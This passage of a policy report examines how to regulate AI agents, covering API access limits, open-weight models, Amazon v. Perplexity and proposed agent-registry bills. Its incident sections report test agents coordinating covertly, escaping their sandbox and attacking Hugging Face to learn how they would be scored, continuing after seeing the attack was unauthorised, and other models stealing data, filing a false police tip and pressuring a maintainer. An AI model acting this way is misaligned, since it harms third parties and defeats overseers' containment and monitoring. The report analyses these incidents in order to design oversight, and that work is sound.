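| Seven months | 2,097 | 3,277 |

In this invented example, even a four-month delay lets defenders fix most of the flaws if they get access quickly. Slow vetting wastes much of that benefit, as when a provider takes two months to approve a hospital's security team. Delay also helps less when there is nothing to repair, since a shop will be about as easy to deceive with a forged invoice in seven months as it is today.

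Banning a single customer achieves even less, because the customer can switch to an open model the same day and lose only the difference in quality. Epoch likens the average gap in general ability to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A gap of that size would matter to a software firm competing for customers, but perhaps not to a fraudster.

The need for expensive computers to run the largest downloadable models is a weaker barrier to misuse than supporters of API controls might argue. By AISI's figures, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. Those are the developers' advertised prices for using the models on their own machines. A criminal who wants no developer involved has to buy or rent machines, which costs more at first. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough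 for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each, a price that might deter amateurs but not a ransomware gang.

A government could instead restrict the release of weights. AISI points out that once weights are released, people can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the copies. But open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The article adds that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models so far. Extending it to American open models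 would not have kept GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 off the internet, because both come from China. A restriction on weights would need international agreement to have much effect, and it would have to apply before release.

### Somebody else's account

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. For example, attackers used a stolen Anthropic key for three weeks. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied partly on passwords and keys that people had accidentally left in public. OpenAI found that they had collected 14 such credentials for Hugging Face alone. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also entered four accounts on four other services. These credentials did not unlock AI models, but API keys can leak in the same way. These cases show that the problem exists, but not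 how common it is.

A reseller creates a similar gap without stealing anything, because it passes on requests from people the provider doesn't know, as the bookkeeping firm does for its 300 shops. Making resellers liable for customers they never checked would give the honest ones a reason to check, but it would do little about a reseller in a country that doesn't enforce a judgment against it.

Foreign providers pose a separate problem because they can offer dangerous capabilities through their own APIs. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights within 11 days. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could control access much as OpenAI does. Yet The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping testers develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. An American law on API customers would not bind Moonshot unless it did business in the United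 States.

American controls might still affect Moonshot indirectly. The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation from other models explains Kimi K3's uneven results. If foreign developers depend on distilling closed models, keeping those developers off American APIs could make open-weight models lag further behind closed ones. The size of the effect would depend on how often the developers can still get access through resellers.

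### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known agent incident of 2026 involved no customers. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, using virtual computers that it believed were sealed off from the internet. It left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never planned to release was responsible for most of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

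Some of the exercises were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed came from that group. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

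The agents were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI would score the exercises. Many already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring software would reject them for cheating. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, none of which improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

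Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led the company to its agents. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

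Identity checks, access tiers and account suspensions could not have prevented any of this, because the agents did not come through the public API. Some of the technology that protects the API might have prevented it, though. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. That second claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring.

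METR's investigation can't settle the point. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them mainly to the days around the attack (Fortune, 2026). Their remit didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to its conclusions. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates, though OpenAI didn't pay the researchers who produced them.

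A developer has to switch off some customer safeguards to find out what a model can do, and that knowledge helps it decide who should have access. A rule on internal use therefore could not require all of those safeguards, but it could require secure containment, live monitoring and a named person with authority to stop a test. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could make such promises binding and let an inspector check the records. It would have to cover unreleased models explicitly. The draft AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a system to others, so it might not cover the internal model behind most of this attack.

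### Other agents that left their tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In one of the six, malicious code that the model had published ran on 15 real computers. Six runs is only about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect rare failures.

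The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines had internet access although the model had been told they did not. The oldest of the three models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks, and OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Both companies have a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but the claim is at least consistent with where the incidents happened.

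Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth Anthropic breach in September. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five known cases in July and August across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also mentions a separate AISI study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That 8% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's much lower rate, because the tests differed and Anthropic counted only break-ins.

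Some of the incidents began with ordinary tasks. On 15 October OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení*. In one, a model that had to answer five questions took 147,451 rows of non-public data from a research organisation and still got the answers wrong. Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). A research lab also found an apparently failed attempt on a Canadian government site but could not confidently attribute it to OpenAI.

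The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes two cases that a rule against hacking alone would handle badly. In one, an Anthropic model practising tasks on random webpages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, using a form open to anyone. In the other, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI ran that test, and Irregular was involved in the earlier breaches, so a rule on internal use should also cover outside evaluators. Otherwise a developer could move its riskiest tests to a contractor.

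### More ability from the same model

A provider usually decides how tightly to restrict a model by testing it before release. Builders can then make the model more effective without changing its parameters. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex initially had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks, meaning that it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. When testers let it use up to 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

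The same source estimates that time horizons on hacking tasks have doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The larger budget was therefore worth about as much as ten months of progress in the models themselves:

log₂ (10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

This probably overstates the effect of the budget. Repeating only the failed tasks can raise the score but not lower it, so part of the gain may have come from the second try. The testers also extended the run without redesigning the scaffold, and a better scaffold might raise the score further. In another example, from *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a wiki page that summarises AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, and 15.6 when testers let it run longer.

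A criminal might make up for the open-weight lag by letting a weaker model run longer, since 10 million tokens would cost only about $8.50 at the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6. AISI's results suggest that this won't always work. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of a similar attack and then stalled, even though it had a limit of 100 million tokens.

Scaffolds also affect how a model behaves. The 100-fold reduction that OpenAI measured depended on ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions, which API customers normally replace with their own. Tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. METR found that the agents in the July incident together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

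A provider can do more about this gap than about the others. It can retest its released models every few months with larger budgets and the scaffolds customers use, then tighten the limits if the results change. It can also cap how long a task runs through its API, but neither step affects a downloaded model.

### Measures outside the API

Checks on cloud computing could restore some control over downloaded models, because many people will have to rent machines to run a large one. The Commerce Department's proposed rule fits this case better than a model API, since someone who rents a machine for an open-weight model does choose what software to run. But the rule covers only foreign customers, and a cloud company can't easily tell a hospital's private model from a criminal's.

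Liability is the most general measure because it depends on the harm, not on how someone accessed the model. The Hawley–Murphy bill, for instance, could apply to a laboratory's own agents as well as a customer's. But liability works better against OpenAI, which is easy to find and able to pay, than against an anonymous user of GLM-5.3.

| Gap | Size | Measure that could narrow it | What would still get through |
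|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | About four months behind in general ability and four to seven in cyber ability | Rules on releasing weights; identity checks by cloud companies | Models already published, foreign releases and privately owned machines |
| Resold, stolen or foreign access | Unknown overall; attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks | Liability for careless resellers; agreements between governments | Thieves nobody can identify and providers in countries that don't cooperate |
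| Developers' own agents | About 700 agents in the largest attack; four breaches disclosed by Anthropic by September | Rules on internal use, covering containment, monitoring and outside evaluators | Unknown flaws in the containment, as at OpenAI |
| Ability added after release | From 3.1 to 10.5 hours in one cyber test | Repeated testing by providers; liability for builders | Private scaffolds that run open-weight models |

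## Controlling agents at the services they act on

An agent can get a model's outputs without passing the API provider's checks. But an agent that pays an invoice still needs a bank, and the bank can refuse the payment whether the agent uses Claude, a downloaded model or somebody else's API key. The owner of a website, account or network can therefore control agents that no model provider knows about.

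Lawmakers can also write rules for these service operators without deciding whether a model API is itself an agent. The bank deals with whatever program logs in with the shop's credentials, not with the API, so a rule for banks can refer to the login, the requested action and the account owner.

### Four things an operator can do

A service operator can recognise an agent, admit it, limit it or refuse it. The table shows how the furniture shop's bank might do each with the bookkeeping agent.

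| Response | How the bank might do it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Look for a label in the request, or for activity too fast for a person | The builder omits the label and slows the agent down |
| Admit | Issue the agent its own key | The shop gives the agent the bookkeeper's password instead |
| Limit | Cap each payment and restrict who can receive money | The agent makes many small payments to a forger already on the list |
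| Refuse | Cancel the key, or demand that a person confirm in the bank's app | The agent returns through another account |

Limits are the most dependable of these because they work even if the bank mistakes the agent for a person. A £1,000 cap on the account stops a £50,000 payment whoever requests it. Recognising agents matters more when the operator wants to treat them differently from people, as an online shop might.

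The bank also knows whether the money moved, which the model provider doesn't. But the bank can't see the bookkeeper's instruction, so a payment to the wrong supplier may look normal.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American case on refusing an agent is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the facts. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI start-up, released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

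Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The two companies disagreed mainly about Amazon's ability to recognize the Assistant. A browser can identify itself to a website with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send a string that revealed when the Assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

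Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site during the lawsuit. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to support her decision. In that case, the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, 2026).

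The courts suspended the injunction while Perplexity appealed, and on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned it. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. They did not reach the later question of whether Perplexity had authorisation, so the ruling does not establish that a user's permission is enough.

They gave three reasons. First, the act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool. Second, the Supreme Court has interpreted access as entering a computer system. The browser on the user's own machine communicated with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did so directly, so the user was the one who entered. Third, courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers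 to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because its earlier opinion had assumed access without discussing it. The distinction is fair, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on where the software runs. The firm behind the bookkeeping agent runs the agent's scaffold on the firm's own server. If the agent logged in to a supplier's website from there, the firm's computer would enter the supplier's system directly, and the supplier would have a better case than Amazon did. The firm could weaken that case by moving the browser to the shop's computer, even though the agent would do the same things on the site.

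The judges described their decision as narrow. They left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could forbid its customers to use agents and close the accounts of those who do, although it might not want to lose those customers. The opinion doesn't require Amazon to admit the Assistant, so Amazon can keep trying to detect and block it.

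On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer for FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, and the August ruling stayed in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The August ruling settled only the injunction and sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon can try to prove its claims with more evidence.

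### A right of entry for registered agents

Under the ruling, an agent that runs in a user's browser has little legal reason to identify itself. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a reason by giving agents a right to use large platforms if their providers register. A discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), appeared in June. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft, judging by Davis Wright Tremaine's summary.

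The draft regulates a "custodial user agent", meaning a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf. The arrangement must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The definition does not require AI, so a simple script might qualify. This breadth does little harm because the definition mainly determines who gets a right of access, and many builders of shopping agents would want to meet it.

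A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. It must also operate in a consumer-facing field, such as retail, social media, personal finance or AI services. A popular chatbot could therefore count as a platform and have to admit other companies' agents. The timber supplier's website would be far too small to count.

The bill would require large platforms to maintain an interface through which users' agents could shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the users. An agent would gain no rights that its user lacked. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this interface as a separate "door" and points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser. Perplexity could therefore register and use the interface, or keep Comet as it is and rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The bill would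 work better if it specified which of these routes an operator may block.

Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The draft counts anyone who runs an agent only for personal use as a provider, so a hobbyist whose home-made scaffold used the interface would have to register too. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves (self-attestation) and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration, so an unsafe agent might operate for months before anyone examined it. Independent bodies could also certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone showed otherwise.

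In return for access, agents would owe their users duties that no contract could remove. Under the draft, an agent must not:

- benefit itself at the user's expense, or act against the user's reasonable expectations;
- use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale;
- pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission.

The provider must also act with the care of a prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can request. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking these duties, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. If a shopping agent secretly steered 10,000 users towards a seller that paid it, the fine would be based on 10,000 violations.

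The ban on passing authority along is particularly useful because users often can't tell when one agent has delegated work to another. The duty of loyalty is harder to enforce. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" (Davis Wright Tremaine's example) may get a much more expensive room than expected even if the agent is loyal. The bill doesn't specify who bears that loss, or when an agent's purchase legally binds its user.

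DLA Piper (2026) traces the idea behind the bill to an earlier bill on switching between online services, which Warner first introduced in 2019. The technology for secure delegation may not be ready yet, and Tech Policy Press concluded that the privacy and security conditions the draft depends on were "not yet in place".

### Finding agents on a network

A hospital or a power company faces a different problem from Amazon's, because agents may already be running inside its network without its knowledge. Employees can start them, and suppliers can embed them in other software. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September to deal with this. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios article on Congressman Mike Lawler's website, the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology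 (NIST) a year to publish standards and guidelines. The article and IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* describe four tasks for the standards:

- **Finding:** an organisation would keep a continuous inventory, in a form that computers can read, of every agent on its network.
- **Verifying:** it would check who built each agent and how secure and reliable the agent is.
- **Monitoring:** it would watch the agents' actions and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter.
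- **Cutting off:** it would withdraw an agent's access when something looked wrong.

To make this inventory, a hospital must decide what counts as an agent. It could start by listing every program that logs in to its systems and marking those in which a model's output selects the actions. This would miss an agent that uses an employee's own login, so the hospital would also need to look for employee accounts whose activity seems too fast for a person.

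The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations. A private hospital, for example, could ignore them without breaking this law. Federal agencies would apply them, and the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer's claim, quoted by IANS, that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" therefore exaggerates its effect.

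The bill's backers also include companies that would benefit from it, such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products. NIST should avoid writing the standards around particular products, though the companies' interest doesn't make the standards a bad idea. NIST has already begun related work without the bill. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what they are authorised to do.

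### How an agent identifier works

Both bills would rely on agents being able to prove whose they are. A user-agent string can't prove this, because any program can send any text as its string. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. Producing a valid signature requires the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

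With the bookkeeping agent, a system of identifiers might work as follows:

1. **Registration.** The software firm gives a registry its legal name, a contact person, a description of its product and its public key.
2. **Certificate.** The registry checks these details and signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to the firm.
3. **Delegation.** The furniture shop logs in to its bank and authorises the product to pay known suppliers up to £1,000 at a time. The bank records this in a signed credential with an expiry date.
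4. **Request.** When the model outputs a payment call, the scaffold turns it into a payment request, signs it with the firm's private key, and attaches the certificate and the credential.
5. **Check.** The bank verifies the signatures, compares the payment with the shop's limits, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificate or the credential.
6. **Revocation.** The shop can cancel its own credential, which stops the agent only for that shop. The registry can cancel the certificate, which stops it for all the firm's customers.

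Revocation works only if the bank learns about it in time. Suppose the bank checks for revocations once an hour and a faulty agent sends one £1,000 payment a minute. The shop could lose up to £60,000 after the revocation. Checking every five minutes would reduce the maximum to £5,000. The bank could instead consult the registry before each payment, but a fault at the registry could then stop every customer's payments, and its operator would learn a good deal about who was paying through which bank.

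The draft AI AGENT Act would have NIST identify or develop standards for most of these steps, including limited and revocable credentials, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate communication of revocations, and records that an auditor can check.

The signature shows only that somebody used the firm's private key, which a thief could have stolen. It doesn't show which model produced the tool call or whether the bookkeeper approved the payment. The firm could also add a dangerous tool without changing its key. The bank should therefore treat a valid certificate as evidence of who is responsible, and still apply its own limits.

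### How many agents there are

A registry that gave each agent a number would need a way to count them. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and his colleagues have pointed out that agents are hard to count when they can copy themselves or share a model. If 300 shops use the bookkeeping product and each gives it 20 tasks a day, the registry could count one agent for the whole product, 300 agents if it counts one per shop, or 6,000 a day if it counts one per task.

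| What counts as one agent | Number | Effect of stopping one |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | Every product that uses the model stops working |
| The firm's product | 1 | All 300 shops lose their bookkeeping |
| A shop's use of the product | 300 | One shop loses its bookkeeping |
| A single run | 6,000 a day | One task ends, and the scaffold can start another immediately |

None of these counts is correct for every purpose. If the product has a fault, the registry should stop the whole product, but if a criminal has taken over one shop's account, the bank needs to stop only that shop's access.

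Copying causes more trouble when the law attaches a limit to each agent. If every agent may spend £1,000 a day, a builder whose agent starts ten copies can spend £10,000 through them. The bank can prevent this by attaching the limit to the shop's account, so that all the copies share one allowance. The draft bill takes a similar approach to responsibility by registering providers, although *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls the result a registry of agents.

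An account or a registered provider can't serve as the unit when nobody admits to owning the agents. Someone could download a model, copy a scaffold to 50 rented machines and use a different stolen password on each. A service operator could block the passwords one by one, but would have no reliable way to tell that all 50 copies belonged to the same person. A court trying to assign blame would have the same problem, and a voluntary identifier wouldn't help because this owner wouldn't use one.

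### Ordinary controls or a new registry

Deven Desai, a law professor, argues that ordinary client-server controls already do much of what people want from new rules for agents. A client, such as the bookkeeping scaffold, is a program that sends requests to a server, such as the bank's, which grants or refuses them. The server can require a login, check what that login is allowed to do, and slow down a client that sends too many requests. Banks, airlines and shops have used these controls on other people's software for decades.

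This argument is persuasive for services that choose which software to admit. The timber supplier could protect its order database by allowing customers' software only to read invoices. It wouldn't need a registry, a definition of agency or a count of agents. The control would also work against an agent built on an open-weight model, which a check on API customers would miss.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents used passwords and keys that their owners had left in public, so a server that only checked for a valid credential would have let them in. A registry would probably not have stopped them either, because an agent with a stolen password doesn't need to present a certificate. Ordinary controls such as shorter-lived credentials and narrower permissions would have helped more.

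The main advantage of a registry is that services don't each have to assess the same agents. If 1,000 shops each had to assess 200 shopping agents, they would carry out 200,000 assessments. A registry or certification body could do 200 and share the results. It could also warn every shop at once when an agent turned out to be fraudulent. Small shops would gain the most, since they can't afford a team to assess agents.

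However, a registry costs money, collects information about builders and may give users false confidence in agents whose builders have only filled in a form. A sensible law would therefore require registration only for privileges such as guaranteed access to large platforms, and let other services rely on their own controls. A builder whose customers all invite the agent in, as the furniture shop's bank does, would gain little from registering.

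### Refusing an agent that competes with the operator

Amazon had both a security reason and a commercial reason to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site. It launched its own agentic products in 2025, and an agent that ignores advertisements costs Amazon money even if the agent is safe. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* (The Indian Express) reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to exclude agents that "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon.

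News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon in the appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the browser maker Mozilla and others in supporting Perplexity (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). Publishers have an interest in being allowed to refuse automated visitors, while browser makers have an interest in being allowed to decide how their software displays and uses a page.

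Amazon's security evidence was weak when the Ninth Circuit examined it. Perplexity argued that it had since fixed the risks that other researchers reported, and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully replicate them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but customers can presumably decide for themselves whether to take that risk. The court concluded that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

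Operators can also have genuine security reasons for blocking agents. Agents sometimes obey instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection, so a dishonest seller could trick one into buying something or revealing its user's details. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that forcing platforms to admit agents could give attackers more ways in. If a platform needed a regulator's permission to block a hijacked agent, it would have to let the agent keep acting while it waited.

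Warner's draft sets out a procedure meant to protect both sides. A platform could set security standards that were reasonably necessary to address a threat, but would have to file them with the FTC, which would publish them. The platform could immediately block an agent that failed the standards, but would then have to give its reasons to the FTC and the agent's provider. The provider would have provisionally 14 days to fix the problem, and could appeal. The FTC could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence didn't support it.

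The draft also covers less obvious ways of shutting out a rival. A platform could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost and risk of providing access. It couldn't redesign its interface mainly to obstruct agents, and it would have to offer competitors an interface equivalent to the one its own agent used. If Amazon's agent could compare prices and place an order in one step, Perplexity's would have to be able to do so too.

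This is a better way to resolve the conflict than a hacking law, which can only declare an agent's entry legal or criminal. The Hawley–Murphy bill, which targets hacking damage, would not settle a commercial dispute over access either. The weakest part of the draft is the appeal, because it has no deadline for the FTC's decision. A start-up that loses access to its largest platform for six months may close before it wins its appeal. A deadline of a few weeks would help, as would a rule requiring the platform to apply the same standards to its own agent.

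The 50-million threshold exempts small operators from these duties, which seems right. If the timber supplier refuses all agents, the furniture shop can order by telephone or buy elsewhere. Refusal by one of the largest platforms does more damage, since a shopping agent that can't use Amazon will be much less attractive to customers, however safe it is.
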